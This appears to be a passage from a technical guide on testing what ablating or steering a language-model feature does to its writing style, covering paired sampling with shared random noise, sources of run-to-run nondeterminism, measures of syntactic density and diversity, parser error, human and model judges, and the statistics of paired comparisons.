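Inverse transform sampling uses one random number for each token it generates. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each token in the vocabulary and as long as that token's probability, then picks the token whose segment contains the random number. It picks each token with the same probability as Gumbel-max sampling, but the two methods can differ in which token they would pick if the probabilities changed and the random draws stayed the same.

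The order of the tokens is arbitrary, but it determines what the model "would have written" with the same random draw. If the order is comma, full stop, "and", the ablation changes 20% of choices and never changes an "and". If the order is full stop, "and", comma, it changes 40% of choices, and every "and" becomes a full stop.

Ravfogel and colleagues explain that no experiment on the model's probabilities can settle which counterfactual is right. They prefer Gumbel-max because the sampled token changes only if the new token's probability rose by a larger factor than the old one's. They also prove that if a sampler adds independent noise to each logit and picks the largest total, only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax probabilities when there are more than two tokens. Some samplers that work differently also meet the condition on when the token changes, so using Gumbel-max is still a choice.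 A claim that ablation would have removed a particular clause from a text therefore holds only for one sampler. The average clause rate in each condition doesn't depend on the choice of sampler.

### Where the pairing weakens

The more often the intervention changes a choice, the sooner the two texts diverge. In the earlier example, ablation lowered the probability of "which" by 0.03 at 4% of positions. With shared noise, this changes a choice at 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.12% of positions, so about 55% of pairs of 500-token texts would be identical.

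Stronger interventions make the texts diverge much sooner. Suppose every token were a choice between two equally likely options, and the intervention changed their probabilities to 71% and 29%, which corresponds to Luo and colleagues' KL divergence of 0.1. Then 21% of choices would change, and half of the pairs would diverge within three tokens.

After the first token that differs, the model is continuing two different texts, and the program adds the same noise to different logits. It may still pick the same common word in both, but the token choices are only weakly linked, and after a forking token the texts may have little in common.

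A shift in position also weakens the pairing. If the intact model writes "The bridge opened in 1932 and carries trains" and the steered model writes "The bridge, which opened in 1932, carries trains", the comma and "which" push "opened in 1932" two tokens later in the second text, where it is sampled with different noise. Relative clauses add tokens, so an intervention that works as predicted will often cause such shifts. Realigning the noise afterwards would mean using some of it twice in one text, which would distort the sampling probabilities. Tying the noise to the position is simpler, although sharing it then helps mostly before the texts first differ.

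### One seed is one sample

A pair of texts generated from one seed is a single observation. In one pair, a relative clause may disappear as predicted, while in the next, two new ones appear. A striking pair picked after looking at several is therefore weak evidence, even if both texts used the same random draws. Corvelo Benz and colleagues used ten seeds for each question.

Each repetition of each prompt also needs its own seed, which every arm then reuses. If 100 prompts all use the same seed, the noise at the first position may be identical for all of them. If that noise happens to be high for "Okay", all 100 answers are more likely to start casually, and the researchers will have much less independent evidence than they would from 100 texts generated with different seeds.

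Greedy decoding needs no seeds because it is equivalent to setting all the noise to zero, but it gives only one text per prompt and hides the size of the change. In the comma example, the model would always write a comma before the ablation and a full stop afterwards, so a shift of 20 percentage points would look like a complete reversal. Greedy decoding would also miss the earlier fall in "which". Adding prompts gives more greedy texts, but they still don't show what the model writes under ordinary sampling.

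### Why identical runs can give different texts

Even greedy decoding can give different text when repeated. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. In BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used for language models, 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1.0 gives a slightly different result from 0.0016 + 1.0 + 0.0027. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the split can change with the batch size, the number of texts the hardware processes together. When two tokens are almost tied, the resulting difference can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the text may then diverge.

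In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's output changes with the hardware and batch size, running four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In one example, the most likely next word was "know" in one run (49.75%, against 43.91% for "have") and "have" in another (46.65%, against 46.64% for "know"). For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of maths problems, over 90% of the answers diverged between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32.

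On harder problems, the length of this model's answers varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in BF16, compared with 120 to 210 tokens for two ordinary chat models. A researcher testing whether a feature makes reasoning longer could easily mistake a change of GPU for an effect of the feature, or miss a real effect because of this variation.

Researchers using shared servers may not control the batch size, which changes with server load. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab says these changes are the main reason that hosted models give varying answers (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company tested this by running one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model with greedy decoding, and got 80 different outputs.

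Even with shared noise, tiny differences in the logits can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) recomputed texts with the original seed to check whether a provider had run the model it advertised, and got the same token over 98% of the time. But they recomputed each token using the original text before it, so a mismatch couldn't affect later tokens. If 2% of choices differed while a model was writing freely, half of the pairs of texts would diverge within 35 tokens without any intervention.

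To reduce divergence between runs, Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for single greedy runs, although it doubles memory use and running time. For sampled text, they recommend many runs. They also built a version that stores the weights in 16 bits but computes in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%. Thinking Machines Lab released code whose results don't depend on the batch size, and Karvonen and colleagues note that this gives identical outputs as long as the model, software and device stay the same. The method in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) brings outputs at different precisions closer together with little loss of speed, but doesn't guarantee that they match.

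### How software uses random numbers

According to Corvelo Benz and colleagues, the standard sampler in PyTorch, a library that many language models run on, is a form of Gumbel-max sampling. Karvonen and colleagues report that vLLM, a popular program for running models quickly, also uses Gumbel-max sampling. vLLM discards the tokens outside the top-k and top-p limits (top-k keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens) before adding the noise, and it accepts a seed as an ordinary setting.

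The same seed can still give different results in two programs. When Karvonen and colleagues ran models through Hugging Face's software, they had to write extra code to reproduce vLLM's sampling. Even then, for one of their three models, the numerical differences between the programs were about as large as those from storing part of the model's working memory in a less precise 8-bit format. Interpretability researchers may be tempted to generate unsteered texts with fast software and steered texts with slower software that allows interventions. The apparent effect of steering would then include the difference between the programs.

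An intervention can also change how many random numbers a program uses. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, draws no random number when top-p leaves only one token. In the earlier top-p example, the intact model kept both "which" and "and", but the ablated model kept only "and". In Ollama, the intact arm would draw a number there and the ablated arm wouldn't, so the two arms would use different random numbers at every later position. According to the paper, vLLM doesn't have this problem.

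Batching can cause a similar problem if one random number generator supplies the whole batch, because a text's noise may then depend on its place in the batch and on which other texts have already finished. The safest solution is to compute the noise separately for each position in the generated text, using the prompt's number, the repetition number and the position. Recreating the noise when it is needed is also easier than storing it, since a 500-token text uses 25 million noise values with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

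### A procedure for paired generation

1. Use the same software, GPU type, number of GPUs, numerical precision and batch size in every arm, and put the same prompts together in each batch. Use FP32 or batch-independent code if possible.
2. Give each prompt and repetition its own seed, and reuse it in all arms, including the control interventions. For paired prompts, count positions from the first generated token, so that a difference in prompt length doesn't shift the noise.
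3. At each position, apply the top-k and top-p limits, then add the noise multiplied by the temperature. Draw noise for the whole vocabulary even if only one token remains.
4. Generate the baseline texts, then generate them again with nothing altered. The repeat run must reproduce every token. It is best to do this after restarting the program, since the altered arms may also run in a separate session.
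5. Repeat the baseline once more with the intervention code switched on at strength zero. This must also match exactly. Adding a zero vector to an activation leaves it unchanged, but subtracting the SAE's reconstruction and adding it back can alter the last digits.
6. Change the seeds and confirm that the texts change. If they don't, the program is ignoring the seeds, and the repeat run passed only because it was decoding greedily or using a fixed seed of its own.
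7. Generate the altered arms, and record where each pair first differs. Keep identical pairs in the analysis with a difference of zero, because leaving them out would exaggerate the average effect.

If the repeat run produces different text, the first token that differs can help identify the cause. If the logits there differ only in their last digits, the cause is probably numerical, and using fewer types of hardware or higher precision may fix it. If the logits are identical but the noise differs, the program is using its random numbers in a different order.

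On a hosted model, it may be impossible to get two runs of the intact model to match exactly, even with the same random draws. Researchers can still compare averages over many texts if they interleave runs of the intact and altered models so that server load affects both equally. They should publish the differences between two runs of the intact model alongside those between the intact and altered models, and shouldn't present any single pair of texts as evidence of what the feature changed.

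## Measuring syntactic and stylistic density

To compare two sets of generated texts, researchers first need to turn each text into numbers. For the invented "which" feature, they could count the word "which", relative clauses of all kinds, or clauses per sentence. These counts can lead to different conclusions about the same texts.

A program can count commas by searching for the character, but it needs a parser to count clauses. A parser is software that works out the grammatical structure of each sentence, and it is likely to make more mistakes on the odd prose that strong steering produces.

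### The basic measures

A clause, as *ArguGPT* (2023) defines it, has a subject and a finite verb, so "it opened" is a clause but "opening in 1932" is not. A T-unit is one main clause together with everything subordinate to it. Two simple ratios are

$$\text{C/S} = \frac{\text{clauses}}{\text{sentences}}, \qquad \text{DC/C} = \frac{\text{subordinate clauses}}{\text{all clauses}}$$

A dependency parser links every word in a sentence, except the root (usually the main verb), to another word called its head. In "the bridge opened", the head of "bridge" is "opened". If the word at position $i$ has its head at position $h_i$, and there are $L$ links in total, then

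$$\text{mean dependency distance} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_i |i - h_i|$$

Parse depth is the largest number of links between the root and any other word.

Researchers usually measure commas, semicolons, relative clauses, passives, nominalisations and hedges as a rate per 1,000 words, $1000 \times \text{occurrences}/\text{words}$. Nominalisations are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "replacement", and hedges are words that weaken a claim, such as "perhaps". Lexical density is the share of words that carry content: nouns, adjectives, adverbs and verbs other than auxiliaries.

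These two invented passages have similar content, and each has 26 words.

> **Plain:** The bridge opened in 1932. It carries trains between two towns. Engineers inspected it last year. Some cables looked worn, and workers may soon replace them.

> **Nested:** The bridge, which opened in 1932, carries trains between two towns. After an inspection was completed last year, engineers said that worn cables may need replacement.

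| Measure | Plain | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses per sentence | 5/4 = 1.25 | 5/2 = 2.5 |
| Subordinate clauses per clause | 0/5 = 0 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Clauses per 1,000 words | 192 | 192 |
| Mean dependency distance | 40/22 = 1.82 | 50/24 = 2.08 |
| Parse depth, averaged over sentences | 2 | 3.5 |
| Commas per 1,000 words | 38 | 115 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 0 | 0 |
| Relative clauses per 1,000 words | 0 | 38 |
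| Passives per 1,000 words | 0 | 38 |
| Nominalisations per 1,000 words | 0 | 77 |
| Hedges per 1,000 words ("may") | 38 | 38 |
| Lexical density | 15/26 = 0.58 | 15/26 = 0.58 |

Both passages have five clauses. The nested one has twice as many clauses per sentence only because it has half as many sentences. The real difference is that three of its clauses are subordinate. Its dependency distance is higher partly because the relative clause puts "bridge" five words away from its verb, "carries", whereas in the plain passage "bridge" is next to "opened".

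One occurrence in 26 words already gives a rate of 38 per 1,000, so a rate from a single short text means very little.

### What the program counts as a clause

Many programs use Universal Dependencies, a standard set of labels for the links between words. *Collaborative Storytelling and LLM* (2025) counts subordinate clauses by adding up six of these labels and uses other labels for relative clauses. One of the six, "xcomp", also covers the link between "looked" and "worn" in the plain passage, so a program using that list would count a subordinate clause there, although "worn" has no subject or finite verb of its own. *AI, write an essay for me* (2023) includes conjuncts in its clause count, but parsers give that label to the second noun in "trains and buses" as well as to a second clause.

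The essay study counts nominalisations by their endings, such as "-ion", "-ment" and "-ance". This would also count "station" and "moment" unless researchers exclude them, and it can miss nominalisations such as "flexibility", an example from *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026). Each of these definitions suits some purposes, but researchers have to choose one before they see the results and publish the exact list of labels or endings.

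### Variety of vocabulary

The simplest measure of lexical diversity is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It is 25/26 for the plain passage, where only "it" repeats, and 26/26 for the nested one. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because words like "the" keep recurring, so it isn't a fair way to compare texts of different lengths.

The Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity (MTLD) is much less sensitive to length. A program reads through the text and keeps a running type-token ratio. Each time the ratio falls to a threshold, usually 0.72, the program counts one factor and starts again from the next word. Then

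$$\text{MTLD} = \frac{\text{words}}{\text{factors}}$$

with a fraction of a factor for any words left over. The program repeats the calculation from the end of the text backwards and averages the two results. A 500-word text with six factors scores about 83, meaning that it takes 83 words on average for repetition to bring the ratio down to the threshold. Neither invented passage ever reaches the threshold, so MTLD is also no use for texts of a sentence or two.

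Density and diversity can move in opposite directions. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), scientific texts paraphrased by language models were lexically denser and had more adverbial clauses than the originals, but their vocabulary was less varied. A claim that a feature makes prose "richer" is therefore too vague to test.

### Biber's features

In 1988, the linguist Douglas Biber published a set of 67 features for comparing kinds of writing and speech, including contractions, past-tense verbs, nominalisations, two kinds of passive and several kinds of relative clause. He counted them in texts from 23 registers, which are varieties of language tied to a situation, such as news reports or conversation. He then grouped features that tend to occur together into dimensions of style, such as "involved versus informational". A text's score on a dimension is a weighted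 sum of its feature counts.

The dimensions can help interpret a result for the "which" feature. Relative clauses with "which" or "who" belong to the same dimension as nominalisations and coordinated phrases. If steering raises all of these, it has probably made the register more formal. If only the relative clauses increase, a syntactic explanation is more plausible.

Biber's categories are also finer than everyday terms. He classifies "may" as a possibility modal and treats general hedges as a separate feature, so by his count neither invented passage contains a hedge.

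### Comparing whole distributions

An intervention could change how much texts vary, or which features occur together, without changing any feature's average. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, compared all 67 features together. They calculated each feature's rate in each text, standardised the rates using human texts from the same register, and used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure how far apart the human and model texts were.

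MMD starts from a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two texts. Nieth and colleagues used the radial basis function kernel,

$$k(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{y} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for texts with identical rates and approaches 0 as they move apart. They set the width $\sigma$ from the median distance between texts. For distributions $P$ and $Q$,

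$$\text{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y})] + \mathbb{E}[k(\mathbf{y}, \mathbf{y}')]$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$ come from $P$, and $\mathbf{y}$ and $\mathbf{y}'$ from $Q$. This is the average similarity within each set minus twice the average similarity between the sets. With this kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

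The distance between two finite samples is above zero even when they come from the same source. Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew pairs of samples from human text to see how large this distance gets by chance. It fell sharply as the samples grew from 50 to 400 texts and more slowly after that, so they used samples of 600 texts, each about 400 tokens long. At that size, the distance was at most about 0.0025 in nearly all draws.

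The researchers compared seven open models with human writers in five registers: conversation, research introductions, how-to articles, stories and news. Every model was further from the human texts than the human samples were from each other. The ranking of the models changed with the register, and larger models were not consistently closer to the human texts. Almost all the models overused nominalisations and present participle clauses (such as "killing all on board"), and in four of the five registers their texts varied less than the human ones. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the ranking, though the researchers tested this only for conversation.

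To apply this method to a feature, researchers would replace the human texts with texts from the intact model. The chance baseline would be the distance between two sets of intact texts generated with different seeds. The altered and intact sets would also need different seeds here, because shared random draws would make many pairs identical and the distance artificially small. The control interventions need the same comparison.

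A large MMD shows that the style changed, but not how. MMD therefore works better as a check for unexpected changes than as the main test of a claim about relative clauses.

### Repeated sentence patterns

Steering might produce more relative clauses that all have the same shape. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) detect this kind of repetition by replacing each word with its part-of-speech tag and looking for tag sequences that recur across a set of texts. If $f(T)$ is the sequence of tags for the text $T$, a template is any subsequence of $f(T)$ that occurs at least $\tau$ times. They looked at sequences of four to eight tags and kept the 100 most common. The phrase ", which opened in 1932," would become a six-tag sequence: comma, relative word, past-tense verb, preposition, number, comma.

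They report three measures:

- The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one template.
- Templates per token is the average number of templates per text divided by the average number of words per text.
- CR-POS is the size of the file of tags divided by its size after compression. Repetitive tags compress well, so a high value means low diversity.

The template rate can be too coarse to show a difference. When OLMo-7B, an open research model, summarised film reviews, 96 to 98% of the summaries contained a six-tag template under every decoding setting tested. An intervention could hardly raise that figure, but it could still raise the number of templates per token.

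CR-POS can also reach absurd values. When OLMo generated text from only a start marker, its CR-POS was about 6 to 7 with sampling and 702.8 with greedy decoding, probably because all the greedy texts were the same and the compressed file stores the text only once.

### Averages and the spread around them

In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) tested how well models reproduce the syntax of a particular kind of text. They gave Llama and Mistral models the first 256 words of a Wikipedia article, the first 180 words of a news article, or only the title of a thread from "Explain Like I'm 5", a forum with simple answers to questions. They parsed the output and compared it with the human originals. They measured parse depth and the Yngve score, which is the average number of left branches from the top of the parse tree to each word. The score is high for sentences whose main verb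 comes late.

On most measures, the models' text varied less than the human text and had fewer extreme values. The exception was parse depth in the forum answers, where the spread was about the same. The averages also differed, often exaggerating what was already typical of the domain. The Llama models' news and Wikipedia articles tended to be more complex than the originals by these measures, while their forum answers were as simple or simpler.

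The baseline has to be text from the intact model, because that text already differs from human prose before anyone alters a feature. Researchers should also plot the full distribution of each measure. If altering a feature removes only the most deeply nested sentences, the average depth might fall very little, yet a reader could notice their absence.

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, found a related loss of variety in news paragraphs. They sorted every phrase into a type of grammatical construction and calculated the Shannon index,

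$$H' = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of construction $i$. It is higher when a text uses many constructions in similar amounts. Human journalists scored highest, and newer models trained to follow instructions scored below older ones without that training. The newer models also received a different kind of prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

### Length and denominators

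The number of times a feature appears in a text mostly reflects the text's length. In Ju and colleagues' data, human news articles averaged 535 words and Llama 2's averaged 718, although sentences in the two sets were about equally long. Even if the styles were identical, the model's articles would contain about a third more of each feature.

Rates remove this problem, but sentence length causes another. Longer sentences have room for deeper trees and longer dependencies. *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a study of Latin texts, reports a correlation of 0.848 between sentence length and tree depth in one corpus. Across its six corpora, mean dependency distance rose from 1.89 words in the corpus with the shortest sentences to 3.93 in the one with the longest. *The risks of mixing dependency lengths from sequences of different length* (2013) discusses this problem. Steering that only made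 sentences longer would probably raise both measures. Researchers can check for this by comparing sentences of similar length across conditions, such as those of 15 to 20 words.

The denominator also matters because language models process text as tokens, while readers and most style measures use words. Suppose both conditions have 6 relative clauses per 1,000 words, but steering makes the model use longer words, raising the average from 1.3 to 1.5 tokens per word. The rate per 1,000 tokens then falls by 13%, from 4.6 to 4.0. Researchers also need to convert the earlier prediction of 1.2 fewer uses of "which" per 1,000 tokens to about 1.6 fewer per 1,000 words, assuming 1.3 tokens per word, before comparing it with word-based rates in the texts.

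If generation stops at 200 tokens, most texts end mid-sentence. The fragment lowers the average sentence length and may lack a clause the model would have generated next. Nieth and colleagues cut their texts at 400 tokens but allowed up to 40 more to finish the sentence. Researchers can instead delete the unfinished sentence in every condition. A text with no finished sentence should stay in the report and count as a failure, since deleting it would hide damage from the intervention.

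### Run-on sentences that look like rich syntax

Sahoo and Shenk's *Creative Collision* (2026) provides a good example of a measure that rose because the text broke down. They computed one steering direction from passages based on Steven Spielberg's films and another from passages based on Martin Scorsese's, then steered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with mixtures of the two. The model wrote 50 short scenes for each of 20 combinations of mixture and steering strength, all from the same prompt.

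At high strength, when the mixture was half or a quarter Scorsese, average sentence length rose to between 280 and 305 tokens. Sahoo and Shenk are surely right that these are run-on sentences caused by disrupted syntax, but a researcher who used sentence length to measure syntactic complexity would report an enormous increase. The averages also exceed the stated limit of 200 tokens per text, and the paper doesn't explain why. The program that measured the sentences splits text into tokens differently from the model, which may account for some of the gap.

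Perplexity would not have exposed the run-on sentences. At the highest strength, the mixtures that produced them had a perplexity of about 8 or 9, compared with about 28 for pure Spielberg steering and 20 for pure Scorsese steering. Sahoo and Shenk therefore call the mixtures more coherent. They argue that the two directions point only partly the same way, so an equal mixture is about 20% shorter than either one and disturbs the model less. That may explain the lower perplexity, but these mixtures still produced run-on sentences.

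Their result for vocabulary has a similar weakness. The type-token ratio was highest when the mixture was three-quarters Scorsese, and they suggest that moral complexity may have made the vocabulary more varied. But texts steered mainly towards Scorsese also got shorter as the strength increased, and shorter texts have higher ratios whatever their content. Using MTLD, or cutting the texts to equal length, would have helped separate the two explanations.

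Clauses per T-unit is harder to inflate with run-ons than clauses per sentence. "The bridge opened in 1932, it carries trains, it links two towns" has three clauses per sentence but one clause per T-unit. Researchers should also report the median sentence length and the share of sentences above some limit, such as 60 words, because a few very long sentences can greatly raise an average.

Data cleaning can hide the same damage. Ju and colleagues removed sentences that had no verb, fewer than 3 words or more than 500 words, and left out texts that the parser couldn't handle. This makes sense for Wikipedia articles full of lists and links, and the trends stayed the same without the length and verb filters. In a steering experiment, however, such rules could delete the broken sentences. Researchers should apply the same rules to every condition and report how much text they removed from each.

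### Parser errors

In a test reported in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026), the Stanford Parser linked 91.3% of words to the right head. At that rate, a 20-word sentence contains one or two wrong links on average. Some errors have little effect on the measurements. For example, linking "between two towns" to "carries" rather than "trains", or the reverse, slightly changes the dependency distance but not the clause count. However, the main measure changes if the parser mistakes a relative clause for another kind of clause.

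Ju and colleagues argue that parser errors should be comparable across human and model texts because the same tools processed both. This assumption is less safe when one condition contains stranger prose. Gude and colleagues found that, even without steering, text from newer models was easier to parse than text from older ones.

To check the counts, someone who doesn't know which condition each sentence comes from should mark the relative clauses by hand in a random sample, perhaps 200 sentences per condition. The sample must include sentences where the parser found none, or the check will miss the clauses the parser overlooked. Precision is the share of the parser's relative clauses that are real, and recall is the share of real ones that it found. A corrected rate is then

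$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r_{\text{parser}} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Suppose the parser finds 10 relative clauses per 1,000 words in the intact texts, with precision and recall both 0.9, and 12 in the steered texts, with precision 0.75 and recall 0.9. The corrected rate is 10 in both conditions, so the apparent 20% rise was entirely due to parser error.

Chatbots are a poor choice for parsing the texts. In the same test as the Stanford Parser, GPT-4o linked only 12.4% of words correctly without examples. *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (2025) reports that language models tend to produce trees that are too flat, which would make parse depth look lower than it is. Language models do better on narrow questions. In the 2026 parsing study, GPT-4 was right 95% of the time when asked about one specific ambiguous construction, so a model could help review doubtful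 relative clauses.

Most parsers will produce a tree for almost any string of words, even an ungrammatical one. The English Resource Grammar, which Gude and colleagues used, is a hand-built set of rules designed to reject ungrammatical strings. The share of sentences it rejects in each condition could be another sign of damage, although it will also reject some grammatical sentences.

### Sampling temperature

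In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had a small Qwen model continue the openings of biographies at four temperatures. MTLD was well below that of the human biographies at low temperatures, close to it at 0.9 and above it at 1.2. Shaib and colleagues found that sentence patterns also became more varied as temperature rose, though only slightly within the range they tested.

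Steering can flatten the next-token probabilities in general, much as a higher temperature does, so using the same temperature in every condition may not rule out this effect. If MTLD rises along with the measure the feature should affect, researchers can generate texts from the intact model at a slightly higher temperature and check whether they show the same change. If they do, the feature may have had no specific effect on syntax.

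### Choosing the measures

The primary measure should follow from the feature's claimed role. Testing a claim about relative clauses requires counting all of them, including those with no relative word, as in "the bridge they built". The last column of the table lists measures that should change little if the effect is specific.

| Claimed role of the feature | Primary measure | Should stay about the same |
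|---|---|---|
| Favours the word "which" | "Which" per 1,000 words | Relative clauses of all kinds |
| Produces relative clauses | Relative clauses of all kinds per 1,000 words | Nominalisations, hedges, topic |
| Nests clauses more deeply | Subordinate clauses per clause | Lexical density, topic |
| Produces cautious claims | Hedges per 1,000 words, from a fixed list | Subordinate clauses per clause |
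| Favours semicolons | Semicolons per 1,000 words | Lexical diversity, topic |

Some secondary measures should change with the primary one. More relative clauses will usually mean more commas and deeper parse trees, so a rise in those is not evidence against the claim. Fewer measures are better, because each one adds a chance of a false positive that must be corrected for in the analysis.

The threshold for calling two measurements "about the same" depends on how much the measure normally varies. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) divides the difference between model and human text by a standard error computed from consecutive passages of human writing. A feature test can instead use the variation between intact texts generated with different seeds.

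### When a judge is needed

No list of words or labels fully captures whether a text is formal, ironic or pleasant to read. Even identifying hedges can require a reader, since "may" expresses doubt in "the cables may fail" and permission in "visitors may cross". A claim that readers would notice a difference also has to be tested with readers, because they can miss a real 10% change in the rate of relative clauses.

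Judges should see two texts generated from the same prompt, unlabelled and in random order, and answer one narrow question, such as which text has longer and more complex sentences. They shouldn't know what the researchers predict. Some pairs should contain two texts from the unmodified model, and others should compare a text from the unmodified model with one from a control intervention. If judges favour one text as often in these pairs as in the pairs that test the intervention being studied, their answers don't support the claim.

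A language model can judge many more pairs of texts than people can, but its answer may depend on which text comes first. Researchers should ask it about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and count a preference only if both answers favour the same text. They should also have people judge a sample of the same pairs.

A judge can sometimes tell from the text itself whether it was steered. If steering makes the model repeat phrases, the judge will soon learn to recognise steered text and may choose a rating to match. Judging therefore works best at steering strengths that keep repetition and coherence close to normal, with both texts cut to the same length at the end of a sentence.

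## Deciding whether the texts differ as predicted

After counting, researchers have a table with one row for each combination of prompt and seed and one column for each arm. In the invented example, the intact model uses "which" an average of 1.5 times per 250-token text, and the expected-rate calculation predicts 1.2 after the ablation. The researchers then have to decide whether the average fell by about 0.3, and whether ablating unrelated features had the same effect.

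### One difference per prompt

They start by subtracting the intact count from the ablated count in each row:

| Prompt | Seed | Intact | Ablated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a bridge | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Describe a bridge | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Describe a bridge | 3 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Explain how to make soup | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explain how to make soup | 5 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Explain how to make soup | 6 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

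Averaging over seeds gives −1 for the bridge prompt and 0 for the soup prompt, and averaging the two prompts gives −0.5. A thousand more texts about the bridge would make that prompt's figure more precise but provide no information about other prompts. The analysis should therefore treat each prompt as one observation, because the evidence for a claim about prompts in general depends on the number of prompts tested.

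Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out this approach for model evaluations. It treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set and analyses the difference on each question, not the two overall averages. If $D_i$ is the average difference for prompt $i$, and $\bar{D}$ is the mean over $n$ prompts, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(D_i - \bar{D})^2}$$

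This is the typical size of the chance error in $\bar{D}$. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of $\bar{D}$.

The bootstrap gives a similar interval by simulation. A program draws $n$ prompts at random from the $n$ in the experiment, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their differences. It must keep all of a prompt's seeds and arms together when it draws that prompt. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions. It is more useful for medians and for rates per 1,000 words, where both the count and the number of words vary.

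If several prompts are versions of one another, the program should resample the whole group. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) asked each of 30 questions in six wordings and resampled whole questions rather than individual wordings. Ignoring such groups can make a result look far too precise. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

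*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing and averaging can help. On a test of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 percentage points before an unpaired comparison is significant. Either pairing the answers by problem or averaging many answers to each problem reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. These figures are for answers scored as correct or incorrect, so the gain for clause counts may differ.

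Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the noise. Miller points out that it changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between questions.

### How many texts the test needs

With one pair of texts per prompt, the required number of pairs is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \,\text{Var}(D)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference the researchers want to detect, and $\text{Var}(D)$ is the variance of the paired differences. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. With these values, $(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2$ is about 7.85.

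Suppose the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual first model for rare events, in which the variance equals the mean. If the two texts in a pair are independent, the variance of their difference is 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.7, and

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 2.7}{0.3^2} \approx 235$$

If the paired counts have correlation $r$, the variance falls to $1.5 + 1.2 - 2r\sqrt{1.5 \times 1.2}$. When $r$ is 0.5, the variance is 1.36 and about 119 pairs are enough.

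Real counts are often more variable than Poisson counts, which raises the number needed, while sharing random draws between the two models lowers it. In the earlier example, the ablation changed a choice at 0.12% of positions, so about 74% of the pairs would be identical over 250 tokens and the correlation could be well above 0.5. Miller's own version of the formula adds the two models' sampling noise as if it were independent, which is wrong when they share draws. Estimating $\text{Var}(D)$ from the differences in a small pilot is safer.

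Using several seeds per prompt raises the number of pairs, because pairs from the same prompt partly repeat the same information. The variance then has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(D_i) = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

The first part, $\omega^2$, is the variance of the true effect between prompts, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between seeds on the same prompt. More seeds ($K$) reduce only the second part. Suppose the total of 1.36 consists of 0.16 between prompts and 1.2 between seeds.

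| Seeds per prompt | Prompts needed | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 119 |
| 4 | 41 | 164 |
| 10 | 25 | 250 |
| 30 | 18 | 540 |

Even with unlimited seeds, the researchers would need 14 prompts. If they took the 119 pairs from the first calculation as their target and used 12 prompts with 10 seeds each, they could reliably detect only a fall of at least about 0.43, nearly one and a half times the predicted fall. Computing time is therefore better used for new prompts than for new seeds, as long as someone can write enough good prompts.

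### Comparison with the control interventions

The correct way to compare a feature with a control is to subtract the control text's count from the ablated text's count for the same prompt and seed, and analyse those differences. Testing each separately against the baseline and comparing the verdicts is a mistake. Suppose that, with 119 pairs, ablating the "which" feature changes the count by −0.30 (interval −0.51 to −0.09), and ablating an unrelated feature changes it by −0.12 (interval −0.33 to +0.09). Only the first change is significant. But the difference between them is −0.18, and if it is about as noisy as the other two, its interval runs from −0.39 to +0.03, so the experiment hasn't shown that the "which" feature has a larger effect than the unrelated one.

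With many controls, researchers can also rank the feature's effect among theirs. If $b$ of $m$ controls lower the count at least as much as the feature does, the one-sided p-value is

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{m + 1}$$

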